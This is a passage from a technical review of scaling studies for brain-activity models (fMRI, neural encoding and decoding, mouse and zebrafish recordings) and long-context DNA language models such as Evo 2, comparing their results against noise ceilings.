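Data came out ahead of network size on eight tasks mostly because larger networks tended to do worse, not because more data helped much. The estimated effects of data are close to zero, and slightly negative for three tasks, while the estimated effect of a larger network is negative on nine of the twelve tasks. For age in ABIDE, a collection of scans for autism research, the coefficient is 0.026 for data and −0.137 for network size. For sex in the Human Connectome Project, both coefficients are negative, but data still counts as ahead because its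 coefficient is less negative. The larger networks may simply be undertrained, because they use more computing at every step and so get fewer steps at equal compute.

The count of eight is also somewhat fragile. It fell to six when Ye and colleagues left out the smallest budgets. Their intervals don't account for variation between repeated training runs, and they didn't correct for testing twelve tasks at once.

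The study also shows that data are scarce. The networks had already gone through their training sets between 3 and 154 times when Ye and colleagues first evaluated them. A formula in which repeated passes lose value predicted the scores with about a third less error than one that counts every pass as new data. More computing can therefore only partly replace new volunteers.

Ye and colleagues used that formula to choose a network for each of two computing budgets, considering only five of the tasks. They then compared the two networks with published fMRI models on other datasets. The larger network had only 10.4 million parameters but the highest average score of all the models. On average, it beat a version of BrainLM that had 111 million parameters and had used about a hundred times as much computing. BrainLM was still clearly better at detecting Alzheimer's disease, with 76% accuracy against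 67%.

That is a good result for a small network, but the formula accounts for only part of it. In a separate check on a slightly different set of tasks, the chosen network ranked 24th of the 42 candidates that Ye and colleagues had trained within the same budget. They decline to use the formula far outside the tested range, because their largest training set is only about 25 times the smallest and they held out no larger one to test a prediction.

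### Two more optimistic results

In *SwiFT V2*, a short conference abstract, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe models on a very different scale, with up to 8.8 billion parameters. They trained the models to fill in hidden parts of whole-volume scans from 49,321 people. To keep training stable, they used a method that transfers settings from small networks to large ones. They report that the loss follows a power law in data, network size and compute.

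When the abstract was written, however, the largest network was still in training and had not reached the loss expected from the trend. Choi and colleagues tested a smaller network, with 1.2 billion parameters, on practical tasks using very little labelled data. It identified a person's sex with 50 to 58% accuracy in three datasets, where guessing gives about 50%. An identical network without pretraining scored 50 to 51%. More labelled data may improve these results, but so far the abstract shows a clean trend in the loss and hardly any evidence that the networks can do practical tasks well.

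Gijsen, Schulz and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-Semantoks*, tested practical tasks from the start. They argue against training a network to fill in the signal, because reproducing a noisy recording uses capacity on noise and passing fluctuations. Their model first groups 457 regions into nine functional networks, which averages out some of the noise. A "student" network then receives one long segment of a scan with parts hidden, and must match a "teacher" network's summary of another long segment of the same scan. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Features that change between the segments don't help with this task, so the student learns to represent what stays the same in a person.

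Gijsen and colleagues trained the model on up to about 39,000 recordings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Linear-probe scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of recordings, and did not plateau on most tasks with data from other sources. Scores also rose on an American dataset of children and young people up to age 22, although the youngest UK Biobank participants were 44.

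The paper calls the relationship a power law, but the score rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Such growth can continue for a long time, but each further point requires more additional volunteers than the one before. With the full training set, the model averaged 52.7% over twelve tasks, compared with 50.7% for a functional connectivity baseline.

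### Why the results disagree

The four studies differ in so many ways that one can't simply line up their curves.

| Study | Input | Training data | Training task | Judged by | Reported effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | Flat map of the cortex | 50 to 880 people | Fill in hidden patches | Loss and probes | About 2% less loss per tenfold data, no gain above 37 million parameters |
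| Ye and colleagues | 100 regions | 2,585 to 63,401 recordings | Match versions of a segment | Probes | At equal compute, tiny effects of data and mostly negative effects of size |
| Choi and colleagues | Whole volume | 49,321 people | Fill in hidden patches | Mainly loss | Power law, with the 8.8-billion-parameter model unfinished |
| Gijsen and colleagues | 457 regions in nine networks | Up to about 39,000 recordings | Match two segments | Probes | No plateau on most tasks |

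Lane and colleagues suggest that their training data were too uniform, and that progress on unfamiliar recordings may require greater diversity as well as more data. The idea is sensible, but the other studies give it little support. UK Biobank is also a single source with a narrow age range, and Gijsen and colleagues found no plateau in its data. Ye and colleagues had 200 sources and found small effects. They also kept the mix of sources the same at every dataset size, so their experiment can't separate diversity from quantity. A direct test would hold the number of recordings fixed and vary the number of sources, which none of these studies did.

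Lane and colleagues retrained CortexMAE on UK Biobank, with ten times as much data as from the Human Connectome Project, but it did worse at recognising both tasks and what people were looking at. They describe the analysis as preliminary because they had tested their UK Biobank processing much less thoroughly, but it suggests that ten thousand hours of one kind of recording can be less useful than a thousand hours of another. In a different comparison, they trained only on the scans of people at rest, about half the total. Recognition of pictures hardly changed, at 30.8% against 31.0% with all the scans, so adding a different kind of scan helped very little on that test.

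The training task probably matters more. Most of the variation in an fMRI recording consists of a few broad, familiar patterns, which a network that fills in patches can learn from a small number of people. More data can then improve only the details, which barely affect the loss. A network that matches segments is trained directly on what distinguishes one person from another, so data from more people should keep helping. Gijsen and colleagues found that removing the match between summaries cut the average score on ten tasks from 52.4% to 47.3%. But Ye and colleagues also trained their networks to match different versions of a recording, so the training task can't explain why their estimates for data were so small.

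Part of that difference probably comes from how much training the models received. Gijsen and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data, so a model with ten times as many recordings also got ten times as much training. Ye and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed in their main comparison. The rising curve in the Brain-Semantoks study therefore shows the combined effect of more data and more training, while the flat estimates from Ye and colleagues show the effect of more data alone.

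Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of measure. In CortexMAE's runs, the sixteenfold increase in data cut the loss by less than 3% but raised the probe's accuracy at recognising pictures by about five percentage points. Brain-Semantoks also improved noticeably when judged by a probe. Loss can also improve without a matching gain on a task. SwiFT V2's loss followed a neat scaling law, but its classification of sex stayed near chance. CortexMAE's age estimates did not follow its loss at all.

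So the studies contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. More recordings seem to improve fMRI models slowly on some tasks, and the improvement is greater when training time grows with the data. The case for very large networks is much weaker, since it rests on an unfinished network.

### Making voxels affordable

These results don't show whether averaging over regions discards information that a larger model could have learned from. To find out, researchers have to train on voxels, which has taken a great deal of compute. A transformer compares every patch with every other patch, so the compute for this step grows with the square of the number of patches. A volume 96 voxels on each side, divided into cubes four voxels on each side, gives nearly 14,000 patches per time step.

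*Omni-fMRI* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by using patches of different sizes. It deletes the empty space around the brain, which makes up more than half of a typical volume, then splits large patches into smaller ones where the signal varies a lot from voxel to voxel. About 4,300 patches remain, so the network makes roughly a tenth as many comparisons.

Omni-fMRI has 157 million parameters and trained in about 32 hours on four GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Wang and colleagues report that NeuroSTORM, an earlier voxel model with only 7.7 million parameters, took about 13 days to train on four GPUs with twice the memory.

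*SLIM-Brain* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also reduces computation by leaving out part of the recording. A small network first processes the whole scan in coarse form and learns to fill in gaps. For each short window of the scan, the program then hides all the others and measures how well the small network can reconstruct them. Only the windows that allow the best reconstructions go to a larger network that works on voxels. That network also skips the background and the hidden patches, which removes about 70% of the total. Memory use falls to about 30% of what comparable voxel models need. The method could discard a brief unusual event, because the windows that best predict the rest of a scan are the typical ones.

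Only Omni-fMRI tests scaling on voxels. It increased the training data from 3,000 to about 50,000 recordings and compared two network sizes on the smaller set. Scores on four tasks improved with more data and with the larger network, but two network sizes are too few to show the shape of a scaling curve. SLIM-Brain emphasizes that its model did better with about 4,000 recordings than rivals with tens of thousands. This is good evidence for the design, but it compares different models, so it doesn't show how much SLIM-Brain would gain from more data.

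There is also some doubt about what the larger voxel models are learning. Lane and colleagues tested Omni-fMRI on recognising tasks and pictures. It scored close to chance on both with its original data preparation, which leaves constant differences between voxels in place. When they removed those differences, it scored 85% on tasks and 13% on pictures, compared with 96% and 28% for the voxel version of CortexMAE. Lane and colleagues have a competing model, but Omni-fMRI did better than every other model they tested at detecting Alzheimer's disease, so the pattern is still informative.

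Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a model that receives voxels with their constant differences intact can detect the shrinkage without using brain activity. Wang and colleagues show that Omni-fMRI improves with more data on several tasks, including Alzheimer's. That improvement may be real and clinically useful, but part of it could come from reading anatomy better, which radiologists already do well and with better images. An easy check would be to repeat the scaling test after removing the constant differences.

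### From falling loss to human performance

No value of the loss corresponds to a particular skill. A 1% drop might mean that a network has found a faint sign of disease, or only that it predicts the edges of patches slightly better. Researchers therefore have to test each skill separately, and some improve more than others.

Even where a skill improves with more data, whether models surpass people early depends on how fast it improves. CortexMAE gained five points on pictures from a sixteenfold increase in data, or about four points for each tenfold increase. If that pace continued, going from 31% to 50% would take over 40,000 times the data, or tens of millions of hours of scanning. This is a crude extrapolation from a single task. Better designs could reduce the data needed, and the noise ceiling could stop progress before 50%. But the estimate suggests that more scanning alone is unlikely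 to produce large gains on this task.

None of these groups gave the tests to people, but an unaided expert would almost certainly do worse than the models. The smallest CortexMAE run, trained on data from 50 people, identified the category of roughly a quarter of the pictures, while someone who always guessed the most common of the 24 categories would be right 7% of the time. Scaling did not change which was ahead, because the model already led with the smallest training set.

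An expert with software would be a much more interesting comparison, and the test would be fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could give a few neuroscientists the same labelled scans that the probes receive, let them use their usual tools for a week, and plot their score as a horizontal line on the scaling curve.

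## Scaling experiments that link brain activity to what is seen, heard or done

The fMRI models in the last section learned from recordings alone. Researchers often also know what a volunteer was watching or hearing, so they can train an encoding model to predict the recording from the film or story, or a decoding model to do the reverse. Either kind can get most of its knowledge from networks already trained on enormous amounts of text, sound and video, and needs the scarce brain data only to learn how that knowledge relates to brain activity.

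### How researchers build the link

The method in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* is typical. Three volunteers each listened to about 95 podcast stories in a scanner, or roughly 20 hours. The researchers fed the transcripts to a language model and copied out the internal values of one of its layers at each word. Then they fitted a separate weighted sum for every voxel:

ŷ(t) = w₂·h(t − 2) + w₄·h(t − 4) + w₆·h(t − 6) + w₈·h(t − 8)

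Here h(t) is the list of internal values at time t, in seconds, ŷ(t) is the predicted signal, and each w is a list of weights for that voxel. The four delays allow for the slow response of blood oxygen. The researchers chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They did not change the language model. To test the fit, they played three other stories to each volunteer five or ten times, averaged the responses, and measured how well the predictions correlated with these averages.

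A high correlation means the network's internal values contain information that also affects the voxel. It doesn't show that the brain processes language the same way the network does, and *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) argues against relying too heavily on such scores.

Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, reversed the procedure for pictures. They trained networks to predict, from a brain recording, the list of numbers that an image model computes for the picture the volunteer was looking at. A program can then use the predicted numbers to choose the closest match from a set of candidate pictures, or pass them to an image generator to produce a new picture. A better generator makes the new pictures more convincing even if the decoding is no better, so Banville and colleagues mainly scored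 the predicted numbers.

### Larger language models and longer recordings

The podcast study, from 2023, tested whether larger language models predict brain activity better. The average correlation across the cortex rose by about 15% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It then levelled off in larger models, up to 175 billion parameters.

The researchers suspect that the plateau came from having too little brain data. With four delays, the 30-billion-parameter model supplies 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 values for each prediction, and the next larger model supplies 4 × 9,216 = 36,864. Each voxel had only about 33,000 measurements, so starting with that larger model, there were more weights to fit than data points. The plateau may disappear with longer recordings.

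Longer recordings helped. With the smallest language model, using ten times as many stories raised the average correlation by 122%. With Whisper, a speech recognition network, ten times as many stories raised it by 144%, compared with 32% for ten times as many parameters.

The study recommends collecting many hours of data from a few people. Its experiment shows that more hours help, but the researchers fitted each model to one person, so they couldn't compare adding hours with adding people.

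Later work changes the language model as well as the map fitted from it to brain activity. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI also improves predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, which record far faster than fMRI.

### TRIBE v2

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, combined text, sound and video in one encoding model. TRIBE v2, which they built at Meta, is the successor to the TRIBE model from 2025. Three pretrained networks process the transcript, the soundtrack and the picture, and a transformer combines their outputs over 100 seconds. A final layer, with separate weights for each volunteer, predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex and in 8,802 voxels below it.

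During training, the program sometimes blanks out one or two of the inputs so that the model learns to handle silent films and podcasts. One time in ten, it also replaces the volunteer's own final layer with a shared one. The shared layer learns what people's responses have in common, and the model uses it to predict responses in people it wasn't trained on.

The paper describes a dataset of over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but the model was trained on only 25 of them, using 452 hours of scans. The 666 hours from the other 695 people were used to test it.

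TRIBE v2 predicted the 25 people's responses to new films and stories significantly better than a linear model with the same inputs. An earlier version had won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which 263 teams predicted the brain activity of four people watching films. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.215 with the measured activity, compared with 0.210 for the runner-up and 0.206 for fifth place. Differences in model design evidently mattered little among the leading teams, which all had the same brain data.

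On the competition's recordings, TRIBE v2 did become more accurate with more data per person. Its accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours, and d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau. Brain-Semantoks improved in much the same way as the number of recordings grew.

### Predicting strangers better than other people's scans

The test on people the model had not been trained on comes closest to a direct comparison between the model and humans. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the brain responses of everyone who watched the same film, then measured how well the model's prediction and each person's recording correlated with that average. In most cases, the model's prediction correlated more strongly. Its lead was largest for 176 people from the Human Connectome Project, who watched films in a more powerful scanner. For this group, the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the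 median volunteer.

This sounds superhuman, but the volunteers weren't trying to predict anything. They were watching a film, and their recordings are full of noise, which a model's prediction doesn't contain. The noise ceiling is a fairer standard. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report one, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If one recording correlates at 0.2 with the average of 175 others, the signal that people share makes up only about 4.5% of its variance. Averaging cancels most of the rest, so the shared signal makes up

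0.045 / (0.045 + 0.955/175) ≈ 0.89

of the variance in the average. A perfect model would correlate with that average at √0.89, or about 0.94. At 0.4, TRIBE v2 is at 42% of the ceiling and explains about 18% of the variance that a model could explain.

The estimate treats the whole cortex as one typical region and assumes that noise is independent between people, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, a model can be twice as good as the typical person's scan and still miss most of what people's responses have in common.

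TRIBE v2 can also adapt to an individual. After further training on at most an hour of a new person's data, it scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on that person's data.

### Classic experiments in simulation

A good encoding model could save scanner time, because researchers could try an experiment on the model first. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this with the Individual Brain Charting dataset, a collection of standard experiments that locate brain areas with known functions. They gave TRIBE v2 pictures that appeared for one second every eight seconds, which is very different from the films it was trained on. The predicted activity correctly identified the areas known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written characters. In the language experiments, the model correctly predicted that sentences shift activity towards the left half of the brain more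 than lists of words do.

The match between predicted and measured maps was statistically significant, but these are textbook results, most of which a neuroscientist could have predicted without a computer. An unaided expert is therefore hard to beat here, and nobody has shown that the model has beaten one.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested TRIBE v2 on a less familiar experiment, an earlier study that scanned people as they looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts, in colour and in grey. The model correctly predicted the direction of 11 of the 14 reported effects, mostly in visual regions. Random guessing would get 11 or more right about 3% of the time if the effects were independent, which they probably aren't. The result is encouraging for a model that had no training on charts, but the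 direction of an effect is much easier to predict than its size.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the fitted map

Developers can try to improve an encoding model by starting from a better pretrained network, adjusting that network using brain data, or collecting more data for the fitted map. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, compared all three approaches for vision. Their study covers more than 600 models and eight datasets, with recordings from implanted electrodes, fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, electrodes on the scalp) and magnetoencephalography (MEG, magnetic sensors around the head). It extends the group's *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024).

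Networks matched the brain better when they had more parameters or were pretrained on more images or with more compute, but the match levelled off in every dataset. Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also matched the brain better, but the most accurate ones all matched it about equally well.

Fine-tuning on brain data produced small gains, typically 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling. One small network's average match over all datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains grew with the amount of brain data and mostly carried over from one recording method to another.

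The fitted map mattered most to the match, which improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of picture-and-response pairs used to fit the map. For most datasets, this improvement didn't level off.

This fits the 2023 language results. In both studies, better AI networks eventually stopped helping, while more brain data continued to help. Progress in general-purpose AI may therefore improve encoding models less than one might expect, and their progress will depend on how quickly laboratories can collect brain recordings. That is a reason to doubt that models will approach the ceiling early.

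### More hours or more people

If brain data limit how fast these models improve, it matters which kind to collect. Banville and colleagues combined eight datasets of brain recordings from 84 people looking at pictures, totalling 498 hours and 2.3 million responses. They trained decoders on increasing shares of the data and tested them on single responses to new pictures.

Performance rose with the logarithm of the recording time for every type of device, again without a plateau, but the devices started from very different levels. To reach a correlation of 0.01, barely better than chance, a decoder needed 57 responses from a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, about 2,300 from MEG and about 5,000 from EEG. 7-tesla fMRI still leads at equal cost. Banville and colleagues estimate that the 7-tesla dataset cost $131,200 to collect, and decoders trained on it reached a correlation of up to 0.372. Judging by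 their curves, EEG would reach between 0.12 and 0.20 for the same money.

The decoders improved steadily with more data from the same person but improved little with more people. In the largest group, doubling the number of people from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. In two of the fMRI datasets, adding people made the decoders worse.

*Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) disputes this finding with an EEG model that decodes videos. Each doubling of the number of people raised the correlation by 0.024, with no sign of levelling off. Below about 50 people the correlation barely changed, so Banville and colleagues' groups may have been too small to show the effect.

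This is a good explanation of why Banville and colleagues found so little, but it doesn't settle the choice between people and hours, because each additional person also adds hours. A fair comparison would hold the total recording time fixed and divide it among more or fewer people. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites an earlier study's conclusion that adding participants helps more than recording each one for longer, so researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

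Other evidence is also mixed:

- In *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), averaging one person's responses to a word in several sentences improved decoding much faster than averaging several people's responses to one sentence. This concerns averaging when the decoder is in use, though, and not the training data.
- Gokce and colleagues fitted the same type of map to each person separately and to everyone in a dataset together. The shared version did better on all six datasets they compared, and raised the average from 0.503 to 0.527.
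- d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on a few people with many hours each, partly because of the 2023 language results, yet their model still works on strangers.

Whether to record more people or more hours from each person probably depends on who will use the decoder. Someone with their own implant or headset can supply many hours of data, from which the model can learn how that person's brain differs from others. A model for patients who spend ten minutes in a scanner has to learn from other people's data. TRIBE v2 suggests that a model can learn the general pattern from many hours of data from a few people, then adapt to each new person using up to an hour of their data.

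### Single neurons in the mouse

Recording single neurons avoids fMRI's slow blood-oxygen signal and its averaging of many cells within each voxel. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in *Nature* in 2025, presents an encoding model of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers trained a single model on recordings from several mice to predict how neurons respond to natural videos. They could then adapt it to a new mouse with very little additional training.

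The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it was not trained on, including noise patterns and coherent motion. This is a demanding test because such patterns contain none of the objects and scenes of natural videos, so a model that had only learned which scenes excite which neurons would probably fail.

Most surprisingly, the model used a neuron's activity to accurately predict its cell type, features of its branches and aspects of its connectivity. The labels for these properties come from MICrONS, a dataset that combines the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with a map of their shapes and connections. They come from nature in the sense that Steinhardt's argument requires, and from a different measurement than the one the model had learned to predict. The model must therefore have learned something about the neurons themselves, beyond the peculiarities of one recording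 method.

Mouse recordings are also becoming large enough for proper scaling experiments. *OmniMouse* (2026) studies scaling on 150 billion "neural tokens". The LLaMA language models in the 2023 study were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, although a moment of one neuron's activity surely carries less information than a word fragment.

### Forecasting a whole zebrafish brain

A larval zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can film nearly all of its brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a forecasting task based on such a recording. The team filmed one fish for two hours as it responded to nine kinds of visual display, and extracted the activity of 71,721 neurons. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and predicts the next half minute. Models are scored on the average absolute difference between predicted and measured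 activity.

Most models beat two simple methods, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and another that looks up its usual response to the display. But given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the trained models (53 of 120 runs) beat the lookup method at predicting activity half a minute ahead. Given four minutes, several quite different models performed almost equally well, including one that treats every neuron separately. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that the models may make too little use of the connections between neurons.

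The benchmark also provides the raw film, so researchers can test directly whether keeping the voxels improves forecasts. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the film and compared it with models given only one averaged trace per cell. Given four seconds of activity, the film model's error at the first step was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the best trace model. Given four minutes, the two had about the same error on the main test.

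Immer and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage:

| Change to the film model's input | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| Sharpness reduced fourfold in two dimensions | 0.0268 |
| Full sharpness | 0.0273 |
| Everything outside the cells blanked out | 0.0267 |
| Each cell filled with its own average | 0.0267 |
| Each cell filled with another cell's average | 0.0272 |

The film model is more accurate because it has the cells' positions and can use the activity of their neighbours. Its error stayed the same when the researchers filled each cell with a single value, which removes the same information as averaging does, including fine detail and the space between cells. The error rose only when they shuffled the cells. A trace model that made good use of cell positions might do just as well with far less computing, since the film model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much.

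This answers only part of the question about parcellation in fMRI. A trace averages over one cell, which is a natural unit, whereas CortexMAE's regional version averages over about 330 voxels, each containing many cells. Averaging can therefore be harmless for traces and still discard useful patterns in fMRI.

The fish data also provide a small test of whether it helps more to add subjects or to record longer from the same one. Pretraining on eight other fish made the forecasts slightly worse (0.0259, against 0.0257 without it), but about 14% more data from the same fish improved them to 0.0253. Immer and colleagues suspect that differences in signal and noise between fish limited the transfer. The mouse model transferred to new animals much better, though it had the advantage of receiving what the mice were watching as input.

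### Why the ceiling is a better standard than people

A single ZAPBench forecast consists of 71,721 × 32 numbers, or about 2.3 million. Nobody has tried to produce one by hand, and a person who did would presumably copy each neuron's recent average, as the simplest program does. "Superhuman" means very little here because every working model in this section already outperforms an unaided expert, except perhaps in the simulated experiments, where the expert only has to name a brain area.

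The noise ceiling better shows how much remains to be done. Gokce and colleagues report normalised scores that vary greatly between recordings. The table below gives the best score among six ways of fitting the map, along with its square, which approximates the share of explainable variance captured.

| Recording | Best score (1 = ceiling) | Explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | 0.846 | 72% |
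| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.723 | 52% |
| fMRI, THINGS | 0.487 | 24% |
| MEG, THINGS | 0.453 | 21% |
| EEG, THINGS (second dataset) | 0.447 | 20% |
| EEG, THINGS (first dataset) | 0.257 | 7% |

The noisiest recordings score worst even after a correction for noise, because dividing by the ceiling corrects only for noise in the test data. Noise in the training data still makes the map harder to fit, but more recordings can reduce that problem. EEG scores therefore have plenty of room to improve before they reach the ceiling, even though that ceiling is low.

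The ceiling also shows where a model has little left to gain. In the 2023 language study, predictions were close to the ceiling in the precuneus and parts of the auditory cortex, but well short of it in the angular gyrus, which researchers associate with meaning. An average over the whole cortex would hide this difference.

Drift in the signal can inflate these scores, however. The 2023 researchers found that the signal drifts during about the first minute of a scan, and that a language model's internal values contain information about how long the story has been running. An encoding model can use this information to predict the drift, which inflated some scores by up to 20%. The researchers therefore removed the first 100 seconds of each test story. d'Ascoli and colleagues had a similar problem with slow drifts, and their scores fell when they removed the drifts. Drift can also raise the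 estimated ceiling, so a score that is high relative to the ceiling may still be inflated.

Nobody knows how accurately a model could predict the zebrafish's brain activity. Some of that activity is random, and some depends on smells, sounds and touches that the experimenters didn't control, so even a perfect model would make errors. Immer and colleagues point out that the fish saw each display too few times for the usual corrections for this unpredictability. The best models' results now differ only in the fourth decimal place, which could mean that they have nearly reached the limit or that they are all missing the same thing. Repeating each display many more times would help settle this, but the fish would then see fewer kinds of display in a two-hour recording.

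## Scaling experiments on long DNA sequences

Noise and a shortage of recordings limit brain models. These problems affect genomic language models much less, because laboratories read DNA letters almost without error and public archives hold trillions of them. Developers can therefore train on DNA at nearly the scale of large language models. It is less clear how much a model can learn from DNA sequences alone, without information about their function.

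### Measuring next-letter prediction

Most of the largest genomic language models read from left to right and give a probability to each of the four letters at every position. Developers score them by the average surprise in bits,

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the letter that actually came next. Papers usually report the perplexity, 2^H, which is the number of equally likely letters that would leave a model just as unsure. A model that gives each letter a probability of one quarter has an uncertainty of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. One that always knows the next letter has 0 bits and a perplexity of 1.

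Suppose a model has an uncertainty of 1.5 bits per letter, which is a perplexity of 2.83. Reducing the uncertainty to 1.4 bits lowers the perplexity by only 7%, to 2.64. Over a gene of 1,000 letters, though, the gain of 0.1 bit per letter adds up to 100 bits, so the better model gives the true sequence a probability about 10³⁰ times as high.

The average also doesn't show which letters account for the gain. Perplexity could fall by the same amount if every letter became slightly easier to predict or if one letter in twenty went from a pure guess to a certainty. A biologist would much prefer the second, because the predictable letters are often the ones that matter to the organism.

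Human performance is not a useful baseline for predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. An unaided person would do little better than chance (2 bits per letter) on an unfamiliar sequence, so a model surpasses them early in training.

### The cost of a million letters

A transformer compares the positions in its input through a process called attention, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Going from 8,192 letters to a million multiplies that number by about 16,000. Some developers shorten the input by grouping letters into tokens, but the model then no longer works on single letters. This is a drawback because a single changed letter can cause a disease.

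Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, used a design called StripedHyena, which replaces most of the attention with convolutions. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs,

y(t) = h₀·x(t) + h₁·x(t − 1) + … + h_k·x(t − k),

with the same weights h, called a filter, at every position. For a short filter the work grows in proportion to the length of the input. For a filter as long as the input itself, a standard shortcut (the fast Fourier transform) keeps the growth only a little faster than that. The layers also multiply the result by other values computed from the letters, so the same filter can have different effects on different sequences. Convolutions are good at picking out short patterns but worse at retrieving one exact item from far back, and the first Evo model therefore kept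 3 attention layers among its 32.

Its successor, StripedHyena 2, mixes filters that span about 7 letters, about 128 letters, and the whole input. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several layouts with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion letters. A network with only attention layers reached a perplexity of 3.09 and the best mixture reached 2.83, a difference of about 0.13 bit per letter.

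The same experiment suggests that little of the prediction depends on distant letters. A network with only long convolutions reached 2.87. A second network replaced two out of every three with short filters, which look only a few letters back, and did almost as well, at 2.88.

StripedHyena 2 still has a few attention layers, so the speedup is moderate. At 40 billion parameters, it trains up to 1.3 times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on inputs of 16,000 letters, and about three times as fast on inputs of a million letters.

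### From Evo to Evo 2

Nguyen and colleagues ran what they believe was the first scaling analysis for DNA. They trained more than 300 models of four designs, and for each compute budget they looked for the best balance between model size and the number of DNA letters used in training. Perplexity fell steadily with compute for every design. Transformers were worst at every budget, and the two designs based on long convolutions improved fastest.

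The result guided the design of Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024. They trained it on 300 billion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and the viruses that infect them, first with a context length of about 8,000 letters and then with 131,000. Evo is now mainly of historical interest, because its training data included no animal or plant DNA and its scores for mutations in human proteins were useless.

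Brixi, Durrant and colleagues at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and several partners described the successor, Evo 2, in a 2025 preprint. *Nature* published their paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in 2026. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion DNA letters and one with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion. The dataset covers all the main branches of life and contains about 8.8 trillion letters, so the larger model went through it roughly once. CortexMAE, by contrast, went through its fMRI recordings 43 times.

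For safety, Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 has a high perplexity on these viruses, and its scores for mutations in their proteins don't correlate with laboratory results. So what it learned from other genomes did not carry over to these viruses, as one would expect if it relies heavily on having related sequences in its training data.

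The larger model predicts letters better than the smaller one, but it was also trained on almost four times as much data, so the comparison can't show how much the extra parameters contributed. They may not all be needed. The developers' code page, *Evo 2*, now offers a version with 20 billion parameters and claims that it matches the 40-billion one at twice the speed.

### Capacity for distant letters and use of them

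Evo 2 can take in a million letters of DNA at once. Brixi and colleagues trained it in stages, first on 8,192 letters at a time, mostly from around genes, and then on longer and longer stretches. To check that the model can retrieve something across the whole input, they hid a 100-letter sequence in a million letters of random DNA, and the model was able to recall it. But random DNA has no switches or genes, so the test shows only that distant letters can affect the prediction, not that the model has learned what they do in a cell.

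Perplexity on real DNA is better evidence. In tests by Ku and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 2.782 at a context length of 32,000 letters and 2.597 at a million. This is an improvement of 0.10 bit per letter, about as much as in the worked example. But some of it must come from extra training, because each longer context came after a further stage of training. Genomes also contain many near-copies of the same sequence, and a model can lower its perplexity by copying from a distant near-copy without learning anything about gene regulation.

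Brixi and colleagues also found a case where the model clearly uses context. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters called codons, and in most species TAA, TAG and TGA all mark the end. In ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, only TGA does. When the researchers inserted a TAA early in a ciliate gene, the model treated it as harmless only if it also received 4,000 to 8,000 surrounding letters, apparently because it needed that much sequence to identify which genetic code applied.

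Designers of new bacterial genes rely on context of a similar length. In bacteria, genes with related functions tend to sit side by side, so *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* uses Evo to continue the sequence from neighbouring genes.

All of this evidence for biological use involves stretches of thousands of letters, but a human enhancer can be hundreds of thousands of letters from the gene it regulates. Working out such a link from the sequence alone would justify the million-letter context, but the published tests don't yet establish that Evo 2 can do this.

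According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), many genomics groups can realistically run DNA language models only on short stretches, such as the region around a single variant, and can't yet use them for million-letter applications.

### dnaHNet and its exponent

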